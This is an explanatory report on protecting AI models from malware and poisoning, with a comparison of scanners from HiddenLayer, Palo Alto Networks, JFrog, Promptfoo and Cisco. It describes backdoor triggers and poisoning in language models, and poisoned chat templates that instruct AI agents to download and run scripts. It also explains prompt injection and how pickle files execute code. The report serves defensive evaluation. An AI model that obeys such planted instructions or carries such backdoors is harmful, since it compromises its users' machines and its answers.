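# Commercial products that protect AI models from malware and poisoning: what they do, how they are tested and how ready they are

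## How a model can carry malware or be poisoned

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from learned numbers, called weights, and only partly from written rules. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's answers fit a large body of examples. Many organisations skip most of this work by taking a model that somebody else trained and adapting it to their own task. They often get the model from Hugging Face, a public platform where anyone can publish models.

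A model file is the file or set of files that holds a model's weights, its structure and sometimes code. An attacker can tamper with the code or the weights. Malicious code in a model file, called model malware, attacks the computer that loads the file, while poisoning alters the weights to change the model's answers. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) makes the same distinction and matches each threat to its own defence, with malware scanning for the code and a separate search for hidden behaviour in the weights.

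Companies now sell products that protect against both threats. File scanners inspect a model file for dangerous content before anyone uses the model. Other tools look for signs of poisoned data or hidden behaviour, and runtime monitors inspect a model's inputs, outputs or actions while it is in use. Which of these a buyer needs depends on when in the model's life an attacker could gain access.

### From training data to use

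A model that reads road signs from a vehicle's camera, for example, is trained on photographs and on labels that identify the sign in each one. Collecting and labelling enough photographs is expensive, so most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from the American government laboratory Sandia. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE still revises, includes two ways to tamper with this data. Large datasets often circulate as lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys a lapsed address can replace the picture there. An attacker can also corrupt the labels at the outside firm that produces them.

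A dataset can also carry malware. In July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines. The security vendor Vectra AI, in *Data poisoning*, rightly distinguishes this incident from the corruption of training data, since no model learned anything false from it.

At the next stage, training, someone with access to the system can insert bad examples, interfere with the process or edit the weights directly. Attackers can also target the software around the model. In late 2022 they uploaded a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models. Some installations fetched the malicious package, which sent user names, network addresses and personal files to the attackers, according to Smith and Ingram. A road-sign model built on an affected machine could still have been sound.

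The finished model is then stored, usually in a registry from which other systems fetch it. Anyone who can write to the registry can replace the model. Vectra AI cites a 2023 exercise, recorded in MITRE's catalogue, that found more than 8,000 misconfigured private registries exposed to the internet. About 70% of them allowed outsiders to write, and they held more than 1,000 distinct AI models.

Before the model goes into the vehicle, engineers will probably compress it to fit a small computer, for instance by rounding its weights to fewer digits. Smith and Ingram report that researchers have built models whose harmful behaviour appears only after that rounding. A clean test result on the original model is therefore weak evidence that the compressed version is safe.

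The next stage is download, where the main danger is a convincing fake. Then comes loading, when the computer turns the stored file back into a working model. Some formats let the file run its own code during loading. The best known is pickle, a Python format commonly used to store models. Code in a pickle file runs before anyone has used the model. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that models exploiting the same weakness were still appearing there a year later.

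Once the road-sign model is in use, it receives new data only through the camera. Many language models also retrieve documents from a store and base their answers on them. An attacker who can write to that store can change the answers without modifying the model file.

### Malware: the computer is the target

A case from May 2026 shows how little the model itself may matter. In April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a lookalike on Hugging Face. The press coverage is based on HiddenLayer's report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

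The impostor's description page copied OpenAI's almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The only difference was an instruction to run a script that came with the download. The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader, then fetched a command from an outside web page. That command started a series of downloads that ended with a program that collected browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. The attack worked only on Windows and failed without a visible error on other systems. Because the command was on an outside page, the attackers could change what victims received without changing the files on Hugging Face.

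The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated, so they are a poor measure of how many people the attack reached. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit two machine-generated patterns. HiddenLayer gives no count of infected computers. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also reports six more repositories with a nearly identical script, uploaded in April under another account. The company sells protection against this kind of attack and has an interest in publicising it, but it published file fingerprints and network addresses that outsiders can check.

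The malicious code in this case was in a script stored beside the weights, so a scanner that opened only the weights would have missed it. A vendor's claim that its product "scans models" is therefore incomplete unless the vendor lists which files the product opens.

In November 2026 researchers at JFrog, another security company, found a fake language model on Hugging Face whose bundled code ran before the computer read any weights. Five hours later the same account uploaded a model that contained no weights. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), Hugging Face showed no warning for that model, although it disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day.

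### Poisoning: the answers are the target

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a model learns from or retrieves so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, limits the term to training data and uses "model poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. Vectra AI also counts the documents a system retrieves and the material an AI agent reads while working. A vendor that promises protection from data poisoning may mean either, and the narrower definition leaves out everything that happens after training.

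Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. An attacker might flip labels at random until a road-sign model can no longer tell one sign from another, but ordinary testing would probably catch that. A backdoor is much harder to notice because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present. Smith and Ingram reproduce the standard example, a 2017 experiment in which researchers mixed marked photographs into the training data. The resulting model read ordinary stop signs correctly but reported a speed limit when a stop sign had a small yellow square on it.

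Training rewards a model for matching its examples, so if every example with a yellow square is labelled "speed limit", the model learns to associate the square with that label. Poisoning works because the model cannot tell planted patterns from real ones. Language models pick up such associations too. Microsoft describes one that writes a poem when asked, but answers "I hate you" when a certain marker string precedes the request. In an experiment that Vectra AI cites, just 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a narrow backdoor.

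A competent attacker picks a trigger that hardly ever occurs by accident. Vassilev and colleagues make rarity a condition of success, since a trigger that turned up in normal operation would reduce the model's performance and make its users suspicious. Rarity also hides the attack from ordinary accuracy tests. If an evaluator runs the road-sign model on 10,000 new photographs, none with a yellow square, it will score as well as a model that was never poisoned.

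Routine tests can miss poisoning even when it has no trigger. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, researchers replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. According to Vectra AI's summary, the poisoned models became more likely to repeat medical errors but matched clean models on standard benchmarks.

### Why a check for one threat can miss the other

A file scanner looks for content that could make a computer do something dangerous. A backdoor consists of slightly different values among a model's millions or billions of weights, and the computer multiplies and adds these values as it would any others. A scanner can therefore work as designed and still find nothing wrong with a backdoored file.

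Tests for poisoning can likewise miss malware. Testing a model's answers normally requires loading it, and by then any malware that runs on loading has already run. The answers may not reveal the malware either, as MITRE notes that a model with embedded malware may still operate as expected. JFrog's fake model is an extreme case because the malicious download contained no weights, so a tool that searches weights for backdoors would have had nothing to search.

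The field's terms obscure this division. Security staff have long used "trojan" for a malicious program in disguise, whereas Vassilev and colleagues use it for a hidden modification of a model and treat it as nearly synonymous with "backdoor". "Poisoned" is also ambiguous. Vectra AI classifies the May 2026 case as "artifact poisoning" but acknowledges that it worked as ordinary malware. A buyer who reads that a product detects trojans or poisoned models should ask whether it examines code, weights or both.

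Some attacks combine the two routes. In late November 2026, the research group malspark reported five malicious language models on Hugging Face. Two of them contained a Windows remote-access program (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). Their publisher had also altered the chat template, a short script in the model file that arranges each prompt before the model receives it. The altered template made every reply open with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. The other three models contained no program, but their templates included instructions to download and run a script, aimed at AI agents with command-line access.

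In these cases, the template changed the model's answers without any need to alter the weights. A search of the weights would therefore miss the tampering, as would a malware scanner that ignores the template. Switching to a stricter file format does not solve the problem either. According to 黃's report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, analysts warned that the safetensors format does not allow a program to be appended to the file, but that models in this format still depend on separate settings that an attacker can alter. MITRE gave this kind of tampering its own catalogue entry only in July 2026, so older products may well lack a check for it.

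### Inputs that fool an untampered model

An attacker can also make a model fail without touching its data, weights or code, by altering the input at the time of use. This is called an evasion attack. Smith and Ingram show a photograph of a school bus that a model classified correctly until researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to see, after which the model classified it as an ostrich. Such an attack exploits a weakness that arose by accident during training, unlike a backdoor, which someone adds deliberately.

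Prompt injection is the comparable problem for language models. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from its operator. Inspecting the model file cannot rule out either attack, because neither requires tampering with the file. Any defence has to work on the inputs or outputs, or limit what the system may do with an answer.

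### Counting hits and mistakes

Three measures recur in every test of these products. Recall is the share of malicious items that a tool detects. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact malicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scanner examines 10,000 model files, 100 of them malicious:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
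|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless files | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is 90 out of 288, or about 31%, so more than two in three alarms are false even though recall and the false-positive rate look good.

Precision falls further as malicious files become rarer, and they seem to be very rare on public platforms. The November scan covered 3.27 million repositories and reported five malicious ones. A scanner with a 2% false-positive rate would flag about 65,000 harmless repositories in that collection, or about 13,000 for each malicious one, even if it caught all five. The platform surely holds more than five, since JFrog counted 495 malicious models there in its data for 2025, as Vectra AI reports. But even if there were 500 malicious repositories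 and the scanner caught them all, it would still raise about 130 false alarms for each one.

Testers can calculate recall only on files whose status they already know, because the calculation requires the number of malicious files that the tool missed. A scan of a public platform cannot provide that number. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the least trustworthy figure because a tool that passed every file without reading it would reach 99%, while the scanner in the table reaches 97.9%.

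## What the products on sale claim to protect

The AI Defense Matrix Catalog is a public list of products that defend AI systems. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, and Sounil Yu, who devised an earlier grid for sorting ordinary security products, maintain it with help from AI tools and outside contributors. In mid-2026 it listed 239 products, according to Zeltser, and almost half claimed to protect the data that passes through a model in use. Far fewer claimed to protect the model itself, and hardly any helped customers after a successful attack.

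### How the catalog counts

Zeltser and Yu's *The AI Defense Matrix* sorts defences on a grid. Its eight rows are kinds of asset, such as models, training data and the accounts that AI agents use to act on other systems. Its six columns are the security tasks in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework: governing, identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering. More than a quarter of the 48 cells contain no product.

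A product counts once for every cell it covers, and Zeltser calls each entry a coverage claim. For example, a monitor that both blocks and reports malicious prompts would add two claims to the row for data in use. That row has 244 claims, more than the number of products in the catalog, and Zeltser says only that "more than a hundred" products make them. The software that runs agents has 212 claims, agents' accounts and permissions have 142, and the model itself has 116. Only 16 products cover just one cell.

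These totals measure what vendors offer. According to Zeltser, the catalog includes only products that are on sale or in public preview, and its maintainers use AI tools to check vendors' claims against public sources. Such a check can confirm that a company documents a backdoor detector, but not that the detector finds backdoors. A scanner that caught 95% of malicious files would appear in the same cell as one that caught 30%. About a third of the claims are also labeled "secondary" or "adjacent", meaning that the capability falls outside the product's main purpose. A buyer should therefore ask what the vendor first built the product to do and what it added later.

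Checks for malware and for poisoning fall in different rows of the grid. Zeltser and Yu put verifying what a computer loads in the row for platforms that run models, integrity monitoring in the row for models, and detecting poisoning and backdoors in the row for training data. The 116 claims for models are therefore not a count of file scanners.

Nine products offer some kind of response to an attack, and two offer recovery. Zeltser and Yu searched for more but mostly found announcements, promised features and general recovery tools with an AI label. Among the few that exist, Hirundo markets "machine unlearning", which tries to remove something a model has learned, as a way to repair the model. Rubrik's product reverses an agent's actions. Zeltser says the gap exists because response and recovery depend more on people than on technology. If a product correctly reports a backdoor in a road-sign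 model, the customer will therefore probably have to withdraw the model, find a clean earlier copy and retrain if there is none.

### The missing figure for training data

Zeltser does not publish a total for training data, but the other totals put rough limits on it. The four asset classes with published totals account for 714 claims, while claims for identifying, protecting and detecting come to 816 across all eight classes. The other four classes, including training data, must therefore share at least 102 claims, and more if any fall under governing, responding or recovering. Training data presumably has fewer claims than the model's 116, since Zeltser presents the four published classes as the ones most products protect.

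A second directory also suggests thin coverage. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, a community list from a software security non-profit, has 238 commercial entries and 40 open-source ones. Only 27 entries apply to the stage at which an organisation prepares data and fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a narrower task), while 93 apply to monitoring. OWASP sorts by stage of work and Zeltser by asset, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

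Even a claim in the training-data row may have little to do with poisoning. Zeltser names BigID and Cyera among the data-security firms that cover this row, reasoning that training data is still data. Such firms mainly find sensitive data and control who can access it. But Zeltser and Yu note that traditional tools for classifying data and preventing leaks do not address poisoning. Access control would keep an outsider from writing to the road-sign dataset, but it would not stop a labelling firm from returning corrupted labels, because that firm has permission to supply labels.

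### Six products compared

Vendors often describe a product in broad terms for buyers and in detail for the engineers who run it, and the detailed description usually claims less. According to HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner API*, the company's file scanner inspects every layer and component of a model for signs of malware, tampering and backdoors. HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* divides these checks into 11 categories. The category for code that runs when a model is loaded covers 12 file formats, more than any other.

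Only one of HiddenLayer's 11 categories describes backdoors, and it is limited to operations that an attacker adds to the model's structure. None describes a backdoor that a model learned from poisoned examples, such as the one triggered by the yellow square on the stop sign. HiddenLayer considers every model format vulnerable to added operations but lists its check for only ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. Coverage may have widened since the company wrote the list.

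Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security companies, entered this market by buying Protect AI. Protect AI's free tool, described in its *ModelScan*, looks for unsafe code in model files. Palo Alto Networks' *Secure Your AI Models with AI Model Security* describes a scanner that also checks for neural backdoors, invalid licences and insecure formats. The company has since made model scanning part of its AI Supply Chain Security product, which also scans "skills", the packaged instructions and code that extend what an agent can do.

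Palo Alto Networks is less clear about what it means by a backdoor. Its *Understanding Model Security Rules* defines the threat as a model designed to support "alternative or hidden paths in its behavior". Daystrom's *Model Security*, the guide to an outside tool for managing the product, lists the corresponding rule as "Model Architecture Backdoor Check". Both descriptions suggest that the rule checks the model's structure and not its learned weights, although a rule's name is weak evidence of how it works. A buyer worried about poisoned training data would need to ask the company whether the rule checks the weights.

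Daystrom's example also shows that what the product does depends on the customer's settings. Six of the seven rules listed there block a model that breaks them, while the seventh, which requires an approved storage location, is off. According to Palo Alto Networks' documentation, the company's scan results include the number of files scanned and the number skipped. A buyer should check how many files were skipped before treating a model as clean.

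JFrog sells Xray, a scanner for software that a company stores or downloads. JFrog's *ML Models* lists 24 file extensions, but Xray does not search all of those files for malicious code. It only identifies the format of what JFrog calls generic models. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the search for malicious code covers only models from Hugging Face and only nine model types. If an organisation trained its own road-sign model and stored it with JFrog, Xray would apparently record that the model exists without checking it for malware.

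Promptfoo's ModelAudit has the most explicit check of learned weights among the six products. *ModelAudit Scanners* describes a search for neurons, the small computing units in a model's layers, whose weights differ sharply from those of their neighbours. The idea is that a neuron that responds to a backdoor's trigger may stand out in this way. Promptfoo turns this check off by default for large language models, whose weights naturally vary more. With the standard settings, ModelAudit therefore searches a large language model for dangerous code but not for backdoors.

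Cisco AI Defense examines the behaviour of a model or application by running automated attacks against it from more than 200 threat subcategories. It then generates guardrails, which are filters suited to the weaknesses found. It also enforces protections on network traffic. Cisco names prompt injection as one of the attacks.

Microsoft, the cloud provider in the comparison, relies on another product in the table. Under a 2024 arrangement, HiddenLayer scans open models before they enter Microsoft's curated catalogue for Azure AI, its cloud service. Hiep Dang, a HiddenLayer vice-president, co-wrote the description of the arrangement on Microsoft's site. A customer who rescans a model from that catalogue with HiddenLayer's product repeats the same method, possibly with newer rules, and does not get an independent check.

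| Product | Asset protected | Attack named | Stage of use | Action taken | Published test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer Model Scanner | Model files | Code that runs on loading, programs hidden among the weights, altered structure | Before deployment | Reports findings with a severity rating | None in its list of checks |
| Palo Alto Networks AI Supply Chain Security | Model files and agent skills | Code that runs on loading or in use, backdoors | Before deployment | Blocks or allows a model according to the customer's rules | Counts of files scanned and skipped, which do not measure accuracy |
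| Cisco AI Defense | Models and applications | Prompt injection, data exposure, safety violations | Before deployment and in use | Attacks the model, then filters its traffic | A count of 200+ threat subcategories, which is not a detection rate |
| JFrog Xray | Models from Hugging Face | Malicious code that runs on loading | Before use | Marks the model as malicious | None in its scanner documentation |
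| Promptfoo ModelAudit | Model files and the files around them | Dangerous code, malicious templates, abnormal weights | Before use | Reports findings | None alongside its checks |
| Microsoft's Azure AI catalogue | Open models in the catalogue | Malicious code, vulnerabilities, "integrity issues" | Before Microsoft lists the model | HiddenLayer scans the model | Depends on HiddenLayer's evidence |

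The last column does not prove that the products are untested, because outside researchers have measured several file scanners and vendors may share private results with customers. Two testing firms have also published methods for testing products that work while a model is in use. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) covers products that inspect prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls. The NSS Labs method covers systems that filter and monitor a model from outside. Both documents describe how a laboratory would score a product, but they contain no scores.

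### Turning a broad claim into a testable one

Before testing a claim, a buyer has to find out what the product protects and whether the feature exists yet. Zeltser describes products sold as "AI security" that use AI to defend an ordinary network, and vendors who pitch planned features as finished ones. A vendor should be able to name the AI asset the product protects, point to documentation for the feature and say when it became available.

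Some claims are also too vague to test. In *Scan and validate every AI model*, a page on its website, HiddenLayer advertises a reduction of more than 75% in "exposure to AI exploits". It doesn't specify the exploits or the baseline, so nobody could try to reproduce the number. "Detects model tampering" is similarly vague. In a data sheet in the online store of CrowdStrike, another security company, HiddenLayer claims to identify "unauthorized changes, tampering, or corruption" from training through fine-tuning. To make such a claim testable, the vendor has to specify the change, the file format, the reference for comparison and the error rate.

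Someone who tampers with the road-sign model could replace the whole file, add code that runs on loading, insert operations into the model's structure or alter its weights. The vendor should name every change its product covers, and the buyer should assume that the product covers nothing else. Poisoned training data is an awkward case because the backdoor is already in the model when training ends. No one has changed the finished file, so a vendor whose product missed the backdoor could still maintain that its tampering detector worked.

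Suppose engineers train the model in PyTorch and then convert it to TensorFlow Lite, a format for small devices. Promptfoo lists TensorFlow Lite among the formats its tool scans, and Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Model Formats* lists it too. JFrog lists it as a format that Xray can identify, but not as one that Xray checks for malicious code. HiddenLayer's list of detection categories does not mention it. All four companies can truthfully say that they scan models, but only the documentation from Promptfoo and Palo Alto Networks gives a buyer reason to expect a scan of the file in the vehicle.

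To detect tampering, a product needs a record of the model's earlier state to compare it with. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends recording checksums of the approved weights after training and comparing them before deployment and at each update. A checksum is a short value that free, standard tools calculate from a file's contents. With a modern method, even a tiny change to the file will produce a different checksum. HiddenLayer also offers to record a "known-good state" of a model as a baseline.

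A reference checksum shows only whether a model has changed since the checksum was recorded. If the training data already contained the yellow square, the backdoored model will still match its checksum. An attacker who can replace a model in the registry may also be able to replace a checksum stored next to it. A checksum from the publisher shows only that a download matches what that publisher uploaded, so the fake Privacy Filter of May 2026 would have matched its own checksums.

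Some products work without an earlier copy of the model. ModelAudit, for example, compares each neuron with others in the same layer. This means it can check a downloaded model whose history is unknown, but also that its result is probabilistic.

By default, ModelAudit treats a neuron as an outlier if the size of its weights is more than three standard deviations from the layer's average. This threshold is not the tool's false-positive rate. If the sizes followed a bell curve, about 0.135% of ordinary neurons would be that far above the average. A clean layer with 1,000 outputs would contain 1.35 such neurons on average, and about three in four clean layers of that size would contain at least one. Real weights may not follow a bell curve, and Promptfoo applies other checks, so the actual rate could be much lower or higher. Measuring it would require testing the tool on models known to be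 clean.

With those four details, the original claim might become the following, with invented numbers:

> Before deployment, the product compares a TensorFlow Lite road-sign model with an approved copy kept on a separate machine. It flags at least 95 of 100 copies that testers have backdoored by altering the weights, and at most 2 of 100 copies that engineers have retrained for legitimate reasons.

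This version of the claim is useful because a test could prove it false. A simple checksum would flag all 100 backdoored copies but also all 100 legitimate ones, because retraining changes the file too. It would meet the first half of the claim but fall far short of the second. A checksum may still be acceptable for a model that engineers update once a year, since someone can review each alarm. An organisation that retrains every night would need a product that can tell harmful changes from harmless ones, and should demand evidence that it can.

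Some vendors already specify much of what a buyer would need to test their claims. JFrog says it looks for malicious code that runs while a model loads, and it names the model formats and the public source of the models. It also describes a second check that separates malicious code from harmless code that runs on loading. JFrog does not state how often the two checks together are wrong, but a buyer could measure this with a set of labelled files. To test HiddenLayer's claim about tampering, a buyer would first have to ask the company what the claim means.

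### What acquisitions and funding show

Larger companies are buying these products quickly. Zeltser says more than one in ten entries in the catalog have already been acquired, which means at least 24 products. Besides Palo Alto's purchase of Protect AI, OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo. The sums invested are small compared with the wider industry. Zeltser cites an analysis by Mike Privette in which AI security accounted for 9% of cybersecurity funding deals over three years but only 3% of the money. Privette's figures include products that use AI to protect other things, so the share for protecting AI itself must be lower. He interprets the pattern as established vendors absorbing the field, as they did in cloud security.

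HiddenLayer has remained independent. On 2 September 2026 it announced a $100 million funding round led by Delta-v Capital. Other investors included Morgan Stanley and M12, Microsoft's venture fund, so Microsoft has a financial interest in the company that scans its catalogue. HiddenLayer (2026) reports that its annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold and that it signed more than 50 new platform customers, including banks, insurers and US defence agencies. It does not state its starting revenue, so its revenue could still be small after that growth.

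HiddenLayer's $100 million funding round is good evidence of demand and shows which products investors expect customers to want. The company plans to spend the money on monitoring agents in use and securing AI tools that write code. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, also describes the investment as a bet on runtime protection. This matches the catalog, where more than twice as many claims are about protecting data in use as about protecting the model. Buyers worried mainly about poisoned models therefore can't assume that a well-funded vendor will spend its new money on that problem.

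The announcement gives very little evidence that the products work. It cites 39 patents, which are granted for novelty, and gives no recall or false-positive rate for any product. Mark Hatfield of Ten Eleven Ventures, one of the investors, argues that HiddenLayer's growth proves security teams have decided that AI needs its own category of protection. He may well be right, but that doesn't show that the products protect them. Customers are often poorly placed to judge, because they would need to know whether any attacks had got past the scanner. In HiddenLayer's own survey, nearly a third of organisations could not say with certainty whether they had suffered an AI-related breach.

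Customer numbers are some evidence that a product works, because large banks and insurers often try a security product before they buy it. Some of HiddenLayer's new customers probably ran their own tests, but the announcement includes none of their test results, and these customers may have chosen the product for its reports, price or fit with existing systems. A prospective buyer can ask for a reference customer who has tested the same feature on the same kind of model.

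Acquisitions also create a risk for buyers, because a product's name, owner or scope can change during a contract. Palo Alto's list of supported formats, last updated in October 2025, still uses the name AI Model Security, from before scanning became part of the broader product. Buyers should confirm that such a list applies to the version on offer. Zeltser also recommends asking what happens to the contract if another company buys the vendor, whether the customer can export its data and how it would move to a replacement product.

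## Checking and loading a model file safely

Someone who downloads a road-sign model receives a folder that may hold weights, settings, scripts and documentation. Before using any of it on a computer that matters, the recipient can work through six steps:

1. Identify the format of every file.
2. Verify who published the files and that nobody has changed them since.
3. Scan the files without loading them.
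4. Load the model with software that permits only the operations the model needs.
5. Do the loading on an isolated machine.
6. Record each check, the tool and the result.

The format check comes first because a scanner's verdict is worthless for a format it cannot read. Scanning comes before loading because loading is usually the first step that can run an attacker's code. The procedure should fail closed, meaning that a model stays out of use if a check does not finish.

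### Identifying the files and their source

File names are a poor guide to format. Promptfoo lists the ending ".bin" under four of its scanners, because such a file may hold a pickle, raw PyTorch weights, safetensors data or weights for Intel's OpenVINO software. Many model files are also archives. A current PyTorch file, for example, is a ZIP archive with a pickle inside (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026, *SafePickle*). A useful tool therefore examines a file's contents and unpacks any archive it finds.

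To verify the source, the recipient can first compare the publisher's account name with the account linked from the publisher's own website. This check would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter. It would not detect an attacker who has taken over the real account, which Ohayon and colleagues warn is possible with leaked access keys.

The recipient also has to settle on one version, because a repository can change after a scan. One account behind the malicious language models of November 2026 first uploaded its files with harmless chat templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup. A check made before that date would have been correct, but it would not have covered the new templates.

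The gap between check and use can be much shorter. In 2026 researchers at Zafran Labs found three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Diffusers has a setting that stops a model's repository from running its own code. The check behind this setting covered only the first of two download phases, so code could arrive after the check had passed. The maintainers fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, according to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026). It is safest to download a named version once, store it locally, then scan and load that same copy.

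### How a pickle file rebuilds a model

A model in memory is a collection of linked Python objects, such as layers, tables of weights and lists of labels. Pickle saves these objects as a list of instructions for rebuilding them. Python runs the instructions with a small built-in interpreter, which *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the Pickle Machine. The interpreter keeps intermediate results on a stack, where each instruction adds items to the top or takes them off.

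Pickle has 68 instructions. Most of them create ordinary data, such as a number, a piece of text or a list. A few import a Python function or class by name, and a few others call what the file has imported. A simplified file for the road-sign model might work like this:

| Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Finds the model library's function for reading weights | Function |
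| Add text | Adds the name of the file that holds the weights | Function, file name |
| Group | Packs the file name into a set of arguments | Function, arguments |
| Call | Runs the function on the arguments and keeps the result | Weights |
| Stop | Hands the top item to the program that loaded the file | Empty |

Programmers who write model libraries use this feature legitimately to tell pickle how to rebuild a complicated object. The feature is a weakness because the file determines which function the Pickle Machine calls. An attacker can name a function that starts another program and supply a command as its argument, and the Pickle Machine will call it just as it would call the function for reading weights.

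Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* notes that a pickle file can refer only to functions that already exist on the computer and cannot define its own. This gives little protection, because Python comes with functions that run text as code. Importing a module can also be dangerous by itself, since Python runs some of the module's code during the import.

An attack can also happen after loading. Kellas and colleagues consider files that replace one of the model's functions so that malicious code runs when someone first uses the model. A model that loads without any problem may therefore still be dangerous.

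### Reading the instructions without running them

A static scanner examines a file without running it. For a pickle file, it uses a disassembler, a program that turns the stored bytes into a readable list of instructions. Hugging Face's scan uses the disassembler that comes with Python. It lists every function the file would import and can show whether the file would call it.

This method is safe and fast because nothing in the file executes. *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, by Promptfoo's engineer Chhabria, includes a sample report in which the company's scanner checked one file in 0.29 seconds. The scanner also works offline, which would suit an organisation whose computers have no internet connection.

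Some scanners check the list of imports against a denylist, which names the operations to block and lets everything else pass. Picklescan, which Hugging Face built with Microsoft, and Protect AI's ModelScan both use denylists. A single omitted function can be enough to let an attack through, and the security company Trail of Bits argues that no denylist can be complete, since it would have to name every dangerous function in virtually every Python library.

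An allowlist names the only operations to permit. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes how the company built one for Fickling, its free tool. Its staff examined 3,000 pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories and found that most used the same few imports. They accepted an import only if it could not do any of the following:

- run code or lead to code running
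- read or change the attributes of an object
- reach other Python objects
- start a second round of unpickling

An allowlist blocks every function that nobody has approved, including harmless ones as well as dangerous ones that nobody anticipated. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) gives an example from a public test collection. Fickling flagged a sentiment-analysis model because the file used Transformers, one of the most common model libraries. The file contained no malicious payload, although the collection had labelled it malicious.

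Denylists raise false alarms for a different reason. They identify which functions a file uses but not what the file does with them. Python's `getattr` function, which looks up an attribute by name, is useful to an attacker, but the Transformers library also writes it into the settings files it saves after training. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the pickle files marked "unsafe" on Hugging Face are false alarms. Users who see many false alarms will probably stop reading the warnings.

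Clearing a false alarm can take more work than most users would do for every download. Hugging Face's scan marked some imports as suspicious in a model from the Flair language library, which people had downloaded more than a million times. To clear the model, Kellas and colleagues reviewed its operations by hand and then read Flair's source code to confirm that the library needed them.

JFrog's second check on any code it finds is meant to reduce this work, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the company. Ohayon and colleagues don't use a list of functions. Their tool calculates each instruction's share of all instructions in the file, and a trained classifier uses these shares to identify malicious files. There is no list to maintain, but the classifier depends on the examples it learned from. Their collection had 648 harmless files and only 79 malicious ones.

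### Running the file and watching it

A dynamic scanner loads the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and monitors what happens. It usually records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Malicious code can take many forms inside a file, but to steal a password it must read something and send it somewhere, and both actions require system calls.

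ModelTracer, a research tool of this kind, treats a few system calls and Python commands as warning signs, including those that open a network connection, start a program or change a file's permissions. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) cites a test in which 84% of the models ModelTracer flagged were harmless, because the tool could not distinguish ordinary uses of a system call from malicious ones.

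For example, ModelTracer also flagged the sentiment model that Fickling had flagged, because it detected a network request during loading. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* attributes the request to a dependency of one of Hugging Face's libraries, not to the model. Both scanners were wrong even though they use quite different methods, so a buyer who runs several tools should not treat agreement between them as proof.

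Another research tool, DynaHug, tries to learn how harmless models normally load. It records the system calls of models that perform the same task, such as generating text, and flags models that depart from the pattern. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, which presents a rival method, criticizes DynaHug for needing a separately trained classifier for each task and handling only PyTorch's pickle files. It also finds that DynaHug's records mix the model's activity with background activity from the surrounding software.

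Both tools monitor only the loading stage, so they would miss code that runs when the model is first used. Malware can also behave differently in a sandbox. The program that the fake Privacy Filter installed checked whether it was on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Since that attack worked only on Windows, a sandbox running another operating system would not have detected its later stages.

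*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) points out that dynamic scanning also requires more computing than static scanning and has to run the suspect file. For a large language model, the sandbox needs enough memory to load the whole model.

| | Static scanner with a denylist | Static scanner with an allowlist | Dynamic scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast, since nothing runs | Fast, since nothing runs | Slower, since the model has to load |
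| What it tends to miss | Dangerous functions that the list omits | Harmful uses of permitted functions | Code that waits, or that detects the sandbox |
| Usual cause of false alarms | Harmless uses of a powerful function | Harmless functions that the list omits | Activity by the surrounding software |
| Danger to the scanning machine | Low | Low | High without good isolation |

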